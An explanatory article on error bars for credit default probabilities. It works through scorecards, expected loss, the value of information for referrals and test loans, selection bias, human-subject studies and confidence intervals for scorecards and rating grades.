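# Uncertainty in Credit Default Predictions: Why Lenders May Need Error Bars on Default Probabilities

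## What is a probability of default, and what is uncertain about it?

A probability of default (PD) is the chance that a borrower defaults within a stated period, usually one year. Lenders estimate PDs with statistical models built from records of past borrowers. They use the PD to help decide whether to grant a loan and at what interest rate, and banks later use it to calculate their provisions for losses and the capital they must hold. Most of these models return a point estimate, a single number with no range around it, so a 6% estimate based on ten thousand similar borrowers looks the same as one based on forty. An error bar is a range around the estimate that shows how far the true PD could plausibly be from it.

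Under the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, the chapter of the international capital standards for banks that use their own risk estimates, a borrower is in default once a material payment is more than 90 days late, or sooner if the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely. For consumer loans, default usually means three missed payments in twelve months, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes default probabilities between 1% and 10% as common.

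### From an application to a number

Suppose a loan applicant has a monthly income of 4,200, one mortgage, credit cards drawn to 70% of their limits and no late payments on file. Lenders traditionally assess applicants with a scorecard, a table that assigns points to borrower characteristics. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) built two scorecards from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers and printed the points, so anyone can score this applicant by hand.

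To build one, the modeller first cuts each characteristic into bins and gives each bin a "weight of evidence": the logarithm of the share of all non-defaulters who fall in the bin, divided by the share of all defaulters who do. Borrowers with no payment 30 to 59 days late have a weight of 0.532, which means they are 1.7 times as common among non-defaulters as among defaulters. For borrowers with two or more such payments the weight is −1.895. A logistic regression then combines the weights:

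$$PD = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Each *x* is the applicant's weight of evidence on one characteristic. The fitting procedure picks the coefficients *w* and the constant *b* that make the recorded defaults and repayments most probable. The sum *z* can be any number, and the formula converts it to a value between 0 and 1.

Points are a rescaling of *z*. Lenders usually quote odds the optimistic way round, non-defaulters to defaulters, and fix two things: the odds at some base score, and the number of points that doubles them. Sinay, Jiang and Jennings (2025), in *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores*, give the standard formula, which rearranges to

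$$\text{odds} = O_b \times 2^{(S-S_b)/PDO}, \qquad PD = \frac{1}{1+\text{odds}}$$

where *S* is the score, *S_b* the base score, *O_b* the odds at the base and *PDO* the points to double the odds. In their data a score of 650 meant odds of about 4.7 to 1, and 30 points doubled them. So 650 corresponds to a PD of 17.5%, and 680, at 9.4 to 1, to 9.6%.

Poretschkin and Naeven use a base score of 600, and each additional 20 points doubles the odds that a borrower will not default. Suppose the lender assigns odds of 14 to 1 to a score of 600, matching the odds in the training data (7,018 defaulters among 105,000 borrowers). On their hand-built scorecard, the applicant scores as follows.

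| Characteristic | Applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Payments 90 or more days late | none | +6 |
| Payments 60–89 days late | none | +3 |
| Payments 30–59 days late | none | +8 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 70% | −15 |
| Monthly income | 4,200 | −2 |
| Mortgages and other property loans | 1 | +3 |
| Total | | +3 |

The total is 603 points, which corresponds to odds of 15.5 to 1 and a PD of about 6%. This is a two-year PD because the outcome variable in this dataset covers two years. A bank that needed a one-year figure would refit the model on one-year outcomes. A single payment 30 to 59 days late would have lowered the score by 22 points and doubled the PD to 12%.

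Many banks then place the borrower in a rating grade, a group of borrowers of similar risk who share one PD. The Basel Committee requires at least seven grades for companies that have not defaulted, and it has banks pool consumer loans in much the same way. A grade's PD must reflect the long-run average of its yearly default rates, which a bank may estimate by averaging the PDs that a model gives the individual members. For a corporate loan, the committee's capital rules use the PD of the borrower's grade instead of the borrower's individual PD.

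Finally, the lender compares the score with its cut-off. If the cut-off is 600 points, or a PD of 6.7%, the lender approves this applicant by a margin of three points, but none of the earlier steps recorded how uncertain that margin is.

Machine-learning models replace the regression but leave the rest of the chain unchanged. A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Sinay and colleagues trained one on 117,022 loans and convert its output, a single number between 0 and 1, to points. A neural network feeds the applicant's data into a layer of hidden units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies a non-linear function to it. A second weighted sum combines the units' outputs, and the logistic formula can turn the result into a PD. This is also a single number, and Mbuvha, Boulkaibet and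 Marwala (2019), in *Automatic Relevance Determination Bayesian Neural Networks for Credit Card Default Modelling*, complained that it comes without a measure of its uncertainty. Tree-based models currently matter more in lending than neural networks do. In workshops with 13 European banks that use AI, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, found mainly tree-based models in credit scoring and neural networks mainly in fraud detection, though they warn against generalising from so few banks.

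### Expected loss

A PD becomes money through the expected loss. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) writes it as

$$EL = PD \times LGD \times EAD$$

The exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower will owe when they default, and the loss given default (LGD) is the share of that amount the bank will not recover. For a €10,000 loan with a PD of 6% and an LGD of 60%, the expected loss is 0.06 × 0.60 × €10,000 = €360.

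The bank will lose either €6,000 or nothing on this loan. The €360 is an average over many such loans, which the bank can treat as a cost and build into the interest rate. Because the formula multiplies the PD by the other terms, any error in the PD changes the expected loss proportionally. At a true PD of 2% the expected loss would be €120, and at 14% it would be €840.

### Two borrowers at 6%

Borrower A has a long credit file and resembles thousands of past customers, so the lender knows that A's PD is 6%, to within half a percentage point. Borrower B's file is nearly empty. With a full file, the lender would put B's PD at either 2% or 14%, and it considers 2% twice as likely. B's average PD is therefore also 6% (⅔ × 2% + ⅓ × 14%).

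Outcome uncertainty, which the technical literature calls aleatoric, means not knowing whether a borrower will default even when the PD is known. As *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in machine learning, puts the point, someone who had the true probability still could not predict the outcome with certainty. Estimation uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, means not knowing the PD itself, because data are limited, the model may be wrong or conditions have changed. Nagl (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Machine Learning with Applications to Credit Risk*, ties the aleatoric part to the data themselves and the epistemic part to the model. A's case is almost pure outcome uncertainty. B's has a good deal of both, and a short calculation shows how easily the second part hides. Let *Y* be 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, and let *p* be the unknown PD. The variance of *Y* splits in two:

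$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

The first term is outcome uncertainty and the second is estimation uncertainty. The total is 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564 for both borrowers. The second term is practically zero for A and 0.0032 for B, about 6% of the total, even though B's PD might be a third of the estimate or more than twice the estimate. A single loan to either borrower therefore has a 6% chance of default and an expected loss of €360. Whether a lender should still treat them differently depends on what it can do about its uncertainty over B's PD.

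Borrowers like B are common, and they are not spread evenly across the population. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked credit reports for 50 million US consumers to mortgage and property records to test how well a widely used credit score predicted later default. Using a model of mortgage lending, they estimate that the noise in the score has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Neither training separate models for each group nor giving the disadvantaged groups more weight in the fitting did much to close the gap. Differences in the credit files, such as few loans or a short history, explained roughly half of it.

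Their result also complicates the two definitions, because a "true PD" is always true given some body of information. If the lender only ever has B's empty file, 6% may be exactly the right PD for people with such files, and the remaining uncertainty is outcome uncertainty. B's PD is 2% or 14% only given a fuller file. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with simulated companies whose default follows from a fixed rule applied to all the facts about them. A short memo contains some of those facts. For one healthcare company, with strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing during a contraction, the probability of default given its memo is exactly 0.123. A longer memo could give the same company a different PD that is just as correct. The practical test for estimation uncertainty is whether more data or a better model would shrink it.

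### What an error bar describes

Outside a simulation, nobody observes an individual's PD. The lender sees only a default or a repayment, and one outcome carries very little information about that probability. If B repays for a year, the lender's belief that B's PD is 2% should rise from 67% to about 70%, and the estimated PD should fall from 6% to 5.7%.

An error bar on one borrower's PD describes how uncertain the lender is about that probability. It can be either of two intervals that are easy to confuse. A 95% credible interval contains the PD with 95% probability, given the data and the lender's prior assumptions; the beliefs about B are of this type. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true PD in 95% of repeated samples, so the 95% describes the procedure rather than the probability that this particular range contains the PD.

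The error bar for a rating grade shows the uncertainty in the grade's average PD. If 600 of 10,000 borrowers in a grade defaulted, and their defaults were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the grade's PD runs from about 5.5% to 6.5%. With 60 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, it runs from about 4.5% to 7.5%. Neither interval applies to individual borrowers. If two-thirds of the borrowers in a grade have a PD of 2% and one-third have a PD of 14%, the average is 6% and its error bar can be very narrow, even though 6% is far from every borrower's PD. The Basel Committee guards against this to some extent. A bank that concentrates its borrowers in one grade must show that the grade covers a reasonably narrow band of PDs.

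A portfolio's error bar is around the average PD of its loans. Errors in individual borrowers' PDs partly cancel in this average, because some are too high and others too low. An error shared by all the loans does not cancel, however many loans the lender holds.

None of these ranges is a forecast of how many borrowers will default. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of 100 new customers with an average PD of 5%, of whom a lender should expect five to default within the year. Even if every PD were exactly 5% and defaults were independent, the count would still vary because of outcome uncertainty, and would be from one to nine in about 97% of such years.

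### Ranking well with the wrong probabilities

Nobody can check PDs one at a time, so lenders check them in bulk, for discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is a model's ability to rank defaulters as riskier than non-defaulters. It is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher PD than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Poretschkin and Naeven's hand-built scorecard reaches 0.850. Calibration is agreement between predicted PDs and the default rates that follow. *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020) compares the two for the bins of a scorecard, in a sample where 52% of borrowers defaulted. Among borrowers with the youngest accounts, the average PD was 70.9% and the default rate was 71%. The match was looser among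 those with the worst payment records, whose average PD was 87% and default rate was 90%.

A model can rank borrowers well but be poorly calibrated, and vice versa. If a model's PDs are accurate, halving them all leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged but makes every PD wrong. Dai and colleagues point out that a model that gives everyone the overall default rate is calibrated but doesn't help the lender identify who is riskier.

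Sinay and colleagues converted the output of their boosted-tree model to points in two ways, with a straight line and with a cubic curve. Both conversions aimed at odds of 4.7 to 1 (a PD of 17.5%) at a score of 650. The observed odds near 650 were 6.6 to 1 with the straight line and 4.3 to 1 with the curve, so about 13% and 19% of those borrowers went bad. The AUC would not have revealed this difference, because both conversions preserve the order of the borrowers, apart from ties after rounding.

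Good calibration does not provide an error bar. Suppose a model gives a PD of 6% to 900 borrowers like B. With a full file, 600 of them would have a PD of 2% and 300 a PD of 14%. About 54 of the 900 will default, which is 6%, so the model passes its calibration check even though it misses each borrower's fuller-file PD by four or eight percentage points. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes the general point that correcting a model's calibration gives the decision maker no information about how far a particular predicted probability may be from the true one.

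## When would an error bar change a lending decision?

An error bar changes nothing for a lender that has to say yes or no to a single loan and cares only about expected profit. This is the strongest objection to reporting one, and it is easy to prove. Suppose the lender earns 5 for every 100 lent if the borrower repays and loses 60 if the borrower defaults. With a PD of *p*, the expected profit per 100 is

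$$5(1-p) - 60p = 5 - 65p$$

This is zero at *p* = 5/65, or 7.7%, so the lender should lend below 7.7% and refuse above it. If the lender is unsure of *p*, it has to average the profit over the values *p* might have:

$$\mathrm{E}[5-65p] = 5 - 65\,\mathrm{E}[p]$$

Profit is linear in *p*, so the average profit depends only on the mean PD. Borrower A from the previous section, whose PD is 6%, brings in 1.1 per 100. Borrower B brings in 3.7 if the PD is 2% and loses 4.1 if it is 14%. Since 2% is twice as likely as 14%, the average is again 1.1, and the lender should make both loans.

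Fear of losses doesn't change this, because a single loan ends in one of two ways and the chance of each depends only on the mean PD. A cautious lender might set its cut-off at 5% instead of 7.7%, but it would turn down both A and B. The proof requires the loss on default to be the same whatever the PD. If a default would lose the lender 70 rather than 60 in the case where B's PD is 14%, the expected profit on B falls to 0.6, which can't be calculated from the mean PD alone.

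*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) states that, in general, someone who maximises an expected value does best by acting on calibrated forecasts without adjusting them. Lenders can check calibration on past loans, so this result also favours the point estimate in practice.

Some decision makers want a guarantee about bad outcomes rather than a good average. For them, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that the right input is a prediction set, a list of outcomes that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability. They should then pick the action whose worst result within the set is least bad. A lender following this rule would refuse every applicant whose set includes "default", even if such loans are profitable on average. The sets also contain outcomes rather than PDs, so they don't separate A from B. A lender with thousands of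 loans has little reason to be this cautious about each one, although errors shared by many loans may justify more caution.

### What it is worth to know more

The proof assumes that the lender must decide now. Suppose it could first find out whether B's PD is 2% or 14%. It would lend only at 2%, earning 3.7 per 100 lent with a probability of two thirds, or about 2.5 on average. Lending without finding out earns 1.1, so the information is worth about 1.4. On a €10,000 loan, the lender should be willing to pay up to €137 for it. It should pay nothing to investigate A, which has the same point estimate, because it already knows A's PD.

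Decision theorists call this amount the expected value of perfect information. Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*, shows that for a broad class of problems it equals the regret of acting on the mean, which is the average amount lost by deciding before the truth is known. The regret is zero if the decision would be the same whatever the truth turned out to be. Aldridge also defines a "decision-stability margin", the share of the actual uncertainty that the decision could absorb without changing. The higher of B's two possible PDs is 8 points above the mean of 6%. If both PDs were closer to the mean, the higher one would reach the 7.7% cut-off at 1.7 points above it, so the margin is 1.7/8, or 21%. With less uncertainty than that, the lender would lend in either case and the information would be worthless.

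The error bar's importance therefore depends on whether it crosses the cut-off, and how far. The table gives the value of learning the PD before making a €10,000 loan, assuming the PD is equally likely to be above or below its mean by the amount shown.

| Mean PD | Decision on the mean | PD 1 point higher or lower | PD 3 points higher or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | lend | €0 | €0 |
| 6% | lend | €0 | €42.50 |
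| 7.5% | lend | €26.25 | €91.25 |
| 10% | refuse | €0 | €22.50 |
| 15% | refuse | €0 | €0 |

Errors of this size don't matter for applicants far from the cut-off. A lender whose applicants mostly have PDs near 1% could ignore error bars for nearly all of them.

### Documents and underwriters

The lender can ask for payslips and bank statements, or refer the application to an underwriter, an employee who assesses it by hand. Neither option reveals the PD exactly, so the lender gets imperfect information. *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (2024) gives the standard definition of the value of such information, which is the increase in expected utility from seeing it before deciding. This is also the most the decision maker should pay for it.

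Suppose B's documents have an 80% chance of looking good if the PD is 2%, and a 30% chance if it is 14%. Good documents lower the mean PD to about 4%, and bad ones raise it to 9.6%, so the lender would lend only after good ones. That earns an average of €156 on a €10,000 loan, compared with €110 without the documents. The documents are therefore worth €46, a third of the value of perfect information.

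Weaker evidence can be worth nothing. If the documents would look good 65% of the time even for a borrower with a PD of 14%, bad documents would raise the mean PD only to 7.6%. The lender would still lend, so it has no reason to ask for them.

The lender has to weigh this value against staff time, delay and lost customers. Even if the documents cost nothing to check, the request stops being profitable once 30% of applicants like B give up rather than send them. The true break-even rate is probably lower, because the applicants with a PD of 2% are the most likely to have another offer.

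### Which applicants to refer

Computer scientists study this choice as "reject-option" prediction, in which a model can withhold a prediction and pass the case on, without rejecting the applicant. Bashar, Astin-Walmsley and colleagues (2020), in *Propensity-to-Pay*, suggest something similar for an energy company that predicts which customers will struggle with their bills. Their model could return "undefined" when a prediction is too uncertain, because a confident but wrong prediction leads staff to help people who don't need it.

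The difficulty is deciding which kind of uncertainty should trigger a referral. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) compares rules that abstain based on outcome uncertainty, estimation uncertainty or the total of the two. Its definitions carry over to lending if the lender measures its loss against perfect foresight. The lender loses 60 per 100 if it lends to someone who defaults, and 5 if it refuses someone who would have repaid. For a borrower with a PD of *p*, the expected loss is 60*p* from lending and 5(1 − *p*) from refusing. Total uncertainty is the lower of these two expected losses at the mean PD. Outcome uncertainty is the expected loss that would remain if the lender knew the PD, and estimation uncertainty is the total minus outcome uncertainty. The table adds a borrower C, whose PD is also either 2% or 14% but for whom 14% is twice as likely.

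| Borrower | Mean PD | Total | Outcome uncertainty | Estimation uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0 |
| B | 6% | 3.60 | 2.23 | 1.37 |
| C | 10% | 4.50 | 3.27 | 1.23 |

B's estimation uncertainty of 1.37 is again the value of perfect information. A rule based on total uncertainty would treat A and B the same, and one based on outcome uncertainty would refer A before B, even though an underwriter has nothing to find out about A. Franc and Paplham prove that, if abstaining has a fixed cost, abstaining whenever the estimation uncertainty exceeds that cost minimises expected regret. If a referral costs €100 on a €10,000 loan, the lender should refer B and C, approve A, and not refer anyone whose error bar stays on one side of the cut-off.

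Their evidence is a simulation in which models learned a curve from noisy points. Over 3,000 trials, abstaining when estimation uncertainty was high gave the lowest regret at every training set size. With little data, using total uncertainty worked almost as well, because most of it was estimation uncertainty. As the data grew, total uncertainty came to reflect mainly noise in the outcomes. The same is probably true for a large consumer lender's typical applicants, so a referral rule based on total uncertainty would fill the underwriters' queue with people like A.

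The measure also has to use the lender's payoffs. Machine-learning researchers often score a classifier by whether it picks the more likely outcome. Under that score, Franc and Paplham's formula gives B an estimation uncertainty of zero, because B is more likely to repay than to default at either PD. The variance of the PD, another common measure, also leaves out the lender's payoffs. It is 0.0032 both for B and for a borrower whose PD is 30% with a probability of two thirds and 42% otherwise, even though the lender would refuse the second borrower at either PD.

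A larger evaluation supports this point. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) compared fourteen methods for estimating uncertainty on images that many people had labelled, so that the spread of labels could stand in for the true probabilities. On one set of 10,000 images with about fifty labels each, the ranking of the methods by how well they identified regret had a correlation of only 0.18 with their ranking in active learning (choosing which new examples to label), but 0.96 with their ranking in ordinary selective prediction (abstaining on the cases with the highest total expected loss). They attribute the high correlation to the fact that, in most of their datasets, the images with high total loss also had high regret. A and B don't fit that pattern, because they have the same total expected loss but very different regret.

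Paplhám and colleagues conclude that researchers should name the decision an uncertainty estimate is for. They also prove that someone who wants to limit both total loss and regret should decide when to abstain using a weighted sum of the two uncertainties, with at least as much weight on estimation uncertainty as on the other. Lenders can't repeat the paper's experiment directly, because each loan has only one outcome and calculating the true regret requires the true default probability.

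Referral rules can also burden some groups more than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that, if noisy or incomplete credit histories are more common in some groups, an uncertainty threshold will flag those groups disproportionately and expose them to more abstentions or more burdensome reviews. Switching from total to estimation uncertainty wouldn't solve this and might make it worse, since estimation uncertainty is what picks out thin files. Whether a referral hurts a flagged applicant depends on what the lender would otherwise have decided. It puts B's approval at risk, but it gives C, whom the lender would refuse on the mean, the only chance of getting the loan.

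### Small loans and lending to learn

C could also receive a small starter limit. At a mean PD of 10%, the expected loss is €150 on a €10,000 loan to C and €15 on a €1,000 loan. If a year of account history then revealed C's PD, the lender could offer €10,000 in the second year in the cases where it is 2%, for an expected gain of about €120. That gain outweighs the expected first-year loss on the €1,000 loan but not on the €10,000 loan. For a borrower whose PD is known to be 10%, the €1,000 loan would have the same expected loss of €15, with no later gain to offset it.

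A starter limit for C is useful only if the lender learns enough during the year to change its decision. If it learns only that C didn't default, its estimate of C's default probability falls from 10% to 9.6% and it still refuses the larger loan. It needs more informative evidence, such as monthly balances and late payments. A starter limit makes little sense for B, because a full-sized loan to B is already profitable and the lender would learn just as much from it.

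The case is stronger when the lender learns about many applicants at once. Suppose a new market segment has an average PD of either 5% or 13%, with equal probability. The mean is 9%, so a lender that looks only at the mean refuses everyone. It then never learns which average is correct, because it sees repayment or default only on the loans it makes. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) studies how to set lending policy under this limitation. *Profitable Bandits* (2018) describes the resulting dilemma between using clients to improve risk estimates and treating them according to the current estimates.

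Suppose the lender makes 200 test loans of €1,000 in this segment, with a total expected loss of €1,700. It should see about 10 defaults if the average PD is 5% and about 26 if it is 13%, so it could usually tell the two cases apart if defaults are independent. If the average PD is 5% and 10,000 such people apply each year, lending to them would earn €175,000 a year. If the lender already knew that the PD was 9%, the test would be expected to lose money without telling it anything new. This calculation leaves out the harm to borrowers, some of whom will default on loans that the lender expected to be unprofitable.

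*Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022) simulates this problem with default rates of around 27%, a gain of 0.2 on a repaid loan and a loss of 0.8 on a default. A "greedy" lender, which always acted on its current best estimates, failed to learn the best policy, while two lenders that explored did learn it. One of them used Thompson sampling, which draws a PD at random from the range of plausible values for each applicant and acts as though the draw were correct. In the segment above, it would approve about half of the first applicants, then more or fewer as the outcomes came in. The method needs an error bar to determine how much it explores. In the simulations of *A Learning and Control Perspective for Microfinance* (2022), the lender explores less selectively, approving every applicant in the first period and fitting its model to the results.

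How much exploration is worthwhile depends heavily on the payoffs. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) sets up the "bank loan problem" with a reward of 1 for a repaid loan and −1 for a default, so lending breaks even at a PD of 50%. In the example here, one default wipes out the profit on twelve good loans, so approving everyone for a period would be far more expensive. Results from the symmetric version therefore probably understate the cost of exploration. Refusing applicants also has a cost. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) points out that counting every refusal as an avoided default introduces bias, because some of the refused applicants would have repaid.

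The best applicants to refer may differ from the best ones to learn from. Paplhám and colleagues tried using the true regret to choose which images to label next. On most of the real-world image collections in one benchmark, this did about as well as choosing at random, or worse. A test loan improves the model for everyone who resembles the borrower, so lending to an unusual applicant may teach the lender almost nothing about anyone else. Referring that applicant may still be well worth an underwriter's time because it improves the decision on their application.

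### Offers that look profitable

So far we have assumed that the lender's mean PD is right. But if the lender selects loans because they look profitable, its PD estimates for those loans will tend to be too low. Suppose 1,000 applicants all have a PD of 8%, but the model gives half of them 6% and the other half 10%, so its errors average zero. The lender approves the 500 at 6% and expects to earn 1.1 per 100 lent, but 8% of them default and it loses 0.2 per 100 instead.

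Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, they overestimate its value on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. If the options are equally good and the errors are normally distributed, the highest of three estimates is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations, and the highest of thirty by about two. The effect shrinks as the true values move apart. Smith and Winkler corrected an error in their simulation in 2007, but this pattern remained.

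Their remedy is Bayesian: pull each estimate towards the average, and pull harder where the error is larger. If *m* is the average PD, *σ_t* the spread of true PDs and *σ_e* the standard deviation of the error, and both are roughly normal, then

$$\text{adjusted PD} = m + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(\text{estimate} - m)$$

If *m* is 8% and *σ_t* is three percentage points, two applicants with the same estimated PD of 7.5% can get different decisions. An applicant with a full file and an error of two points has an adjusted PD of 7.65%, just below the cut-off. With a thin file and an error of four points, the adjusted PD is 7.82%, which is above the cut-off, so the lender should refuse. The lender still needs only the mean PD, but has to know the size of the error to calculate it correctly.

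A model that is calibrated separately for thin and full files already contains this adjustment, which supports the objection. But competition can bring the problem back. If three lenders make unbiased estimates with independent errors of two points, and the borrower takes the cheapest offer, the winning lender will have underestimated the PD by 1.7 points on average. A calibration check on all applicants would miss this, because those who accept an offer aren't a random sample of those who receive one.

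### What people do with the number

A referral is useful only if the person who handles it makes good use of the model's output. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether better-calibrated predictions change people's lending decisions. They recruited 175 US workers online to play bank loan officers and showed each worker 20 loans from a public dataset. For each loan, workers rated how likely they were to approve it from 1 to 5, saw a neural network's probability that the borrower would repay, and could then revise their rating. Afterwards they learned the outcome and rated their trust in the model.

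The pay was $2 plus a bonus. A rating of 5 earned 10 cents if the borrower repaid and lost 10 cents if not, and a rating of 4 earned or lost 5 cents. Ratings of 1 and 2 paid out the opposite way, and a 3 paid nothing. The average bonus was 31 cents.

Five groups of 35 people saw different versions of the probability: the network's raw output, a calibrated version, each of these with a psychological correction, and a control in which the outcomes were random. The correction is based on prospect theory, which holds that people underweight high probabilities when they judge risk. With the curve Nizri and colleagues used, a repayment probability of 94% feels like about 84%, so the display would have to show nearly 99% for the probability to feel like 94%.

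Calibration alone made almost no difference. Approval ratings followed the calibrated probabilities slightly less closely than the raw ones. They followed the calibrated and corrected probabilities most closely, and the difference was significant against every group except the one that saw the corrected raw output. Reported trust was lowest in the random control group and didn't differ significantly among the others. The experiment was a mild test of calibration, since the raw probabilities were off by only about six percentage points on average. The drawback of the correction is that it would show a borrower with a PD of 6% as having one of about 1.4%, and anyone who put that figure into the profit formula would expect to earn 4.1 per 100 instead of 1.1.

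The experiment has little bearing on error bars. Participants saw a single probability for each loan, not a range, and a range would not have helped them earn a larger bonus. They could maximise the bonus by rating a loan 5 if repayment was more likely than not and 1 otherwise, so only the mean probability mattered.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan requests, most of them with help from a model that displayed a confidence score computed from its estimation uncertainty. High confidence multiplied the odds that people agreed with the model by about 3.4. Relying on the score was not necessarily wise, because in the loans chosen for the study, the model was right on two of the four high-confidence cases and three of the four low-confidence ones.

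Only Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, compared a single probability with a range. Their 600 participants classified people from one of three datasets, including one of German loan applicants. Participants who saw a range were not significantly more accurate than those who saw a single probability (p = 0.60). The ranges came from rescoring each person 100 times with small random changes to the data, so they measured sensitivity to noise more than a shortage of data. Marusich and colleagues also checked the ranges against known outcomes before showing them, and said that using the method without this check would be "reckless and naive".

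The null result is also expected from the proof at the start of this section, because participants had to choose one of two answers and couldn't ask for more information. A real test would let people pay for documents or pass a case on, and would compare how often they did so for borrowers like B and borrowers like A.

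## How large is the error in a scorecard's probability?

A lender whose scorecard comes from a logistic regression can put an error bar on any PD with numbers that its software has already calculated. Besides the coefficients, the fitting procedure produces their covariance matrix, which records how far off each coefficient might be and which of these errors tend to go together. If the past borrowers have characteristics $x_i$ (with a 1 added for the constant) and fitted PDs $p_i$, the matrix is

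$$\Sigma = \left(\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

An applicant with characteristics *x* has a log-odds of default *z*, whose standard error is

$$SE(z) = \sqrt{x^{\top}\Sigma\, x}$$

The 95% confidence interval for *z* runs from *z* − 1.96 *SE* to *z* + 1.96 *SE*. The logistic formula converts both ends into PDs.

Suppose a small lender has 1,000 past borrowers and records one characteristic, whether the borrower missed a payment in the year before applying. Of the 100 who did, 20 defaulted. Of the other 900, 54 defaulted. The regression gives a constant of −2.75 and a coefficient of 1.37, with the covariance matrix

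$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0197 & -0.0197 \\ -0.0197 & 0.0822 \end{pmatrix}$$

For an applicant with a missed payment, *z* is −1.39 and the PD is 20%. The variance of *z* is 0.0197 + 0.0822 − 2 × 0.0197 = 0.0625, so the standard error is 0.25. The interval for *z* is −1.88 to −0.90, which corresponds to a PD of 13% to 29%. For an applicant without a missed payment, the PD is 6% and the interval is 4.6% to 7.8%. The upper end is just above the 7.7% cut-off used in the previous section.

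The error depends more on the number of defaults than on the number of borrowers. In a group with *d* defaults and *r* repayments, the standard error of the log-odds is √(1/*d* + 1/*r*), and 1/*d* is usually much larger than 1/*r*. Large consumer lenders have plenty of both defaults and repayments. For Poretschkin and Naeven's scorecard, with 7,018 defaulters, the formula gives an interval of roughly 5.9% to 6.1% for a borrower with average characteristics and a PD of 6%.

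The bootstrap produces an interval without the covariance matrix. The lender draws 1,000 borrowers at random from its 1,000 records, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It refits the model to this sample and recalculates the applicant's PD. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the PDs form the interval, which for the applicant with a missed payment would be about 12% to 28%. This takes longer, but the lender can repeat every modelling step in each round, including choosing the characteristics and cutting the bins, which the covariance matrix method treats as fixed.

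The interval is lost when the lender converts the model to points, although it can be expressed in points too. If 20 points double the odds, one unit of log-odds is 28.9 points, and the score of the applicant with a missed payment has an error bar of about 14 points either way. But a points table has one whole number for each bin and no covariance matrix. Adding a column of standard errors wouldn't be enough, because the errors in different coefficients are correlated and can't be added up row by row. For a scorecard with six characteristics and a constant, the lender would have to keep 28 variances and covariances. With a very large sample, it might choose not to keep them, since rounding six rows to whole points adds an error of about 0.7 points, more than the 0.4 points of sampling error for the average borrower above.

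This interval describes the average for people with the same recorded characteristics, just as a grade's error bar describes the average for borrowers in that grade. It would be very narrow even for borrower B if thousands of past borrowers had files as empty as B's.

### Error bars for rating grades

A grade's PD is simpler to estimate, because it's a count divided by another count. With 20 defaults among 1,000 borrowers, the estimate is 2%. The textbook interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 1.1% to 2.9%, but it takes the standard error at the estimated PD, as though that were the true one. The Wilson interval instead contains every PD *p* that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate when the standard error is calculated at *p* itself:

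$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Solving for *p* gives 1.3% to 3.1%. The interval extends further above the observed rate than below it, as it should for a rare event, because a true PD of 3% is more likely to produce 20 or fewer defaults than a true PD of 1% is to produce 20 or more.

With no defaults, the textbook interval shrinks to the single value zero. The lender can still calculate how high the PD could be before a record of no defaults became implausible. If 500 independent borrowers each have a PD of *p*, the chance of no defaults is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. This falls to 5% at *p* = 0.6%, which is therefore the 95% upper confidence bound.

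Banks have many portfolios like this, such as loans to governments, to other banks and to large projects. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, proposed a way to estimate a PD for every grade even when nobody has defaulted. They assume only that the bank has ranked its grades correctly, so that grade A is no riskier than B, and B no riskier than C. A's PD can then be at most equal to those of B and C, so the bank pools all three grades to find A's upper bound. It pools B and C to find B's, and uses C alone to find C's. They call this "most prudent estimation". Their example has 800 borrowers, and the bounds below assume independent defaults.

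| Grade | Borrowers | Borrowers pooled | 95% bound, no defaults | 95% bound, two defaults in B and one in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 800 | 0.37% | 0.97% |
| B | 400 | 700 | 0.43% | 1.10% |
| C | 300 | 300 | 0.99% | 1.57% |

Without pooling, the 100 borrowers in A, none of whom defaulted, would have a bound of 2.95%. This is three times C's bound, only because A has so few borrowers.

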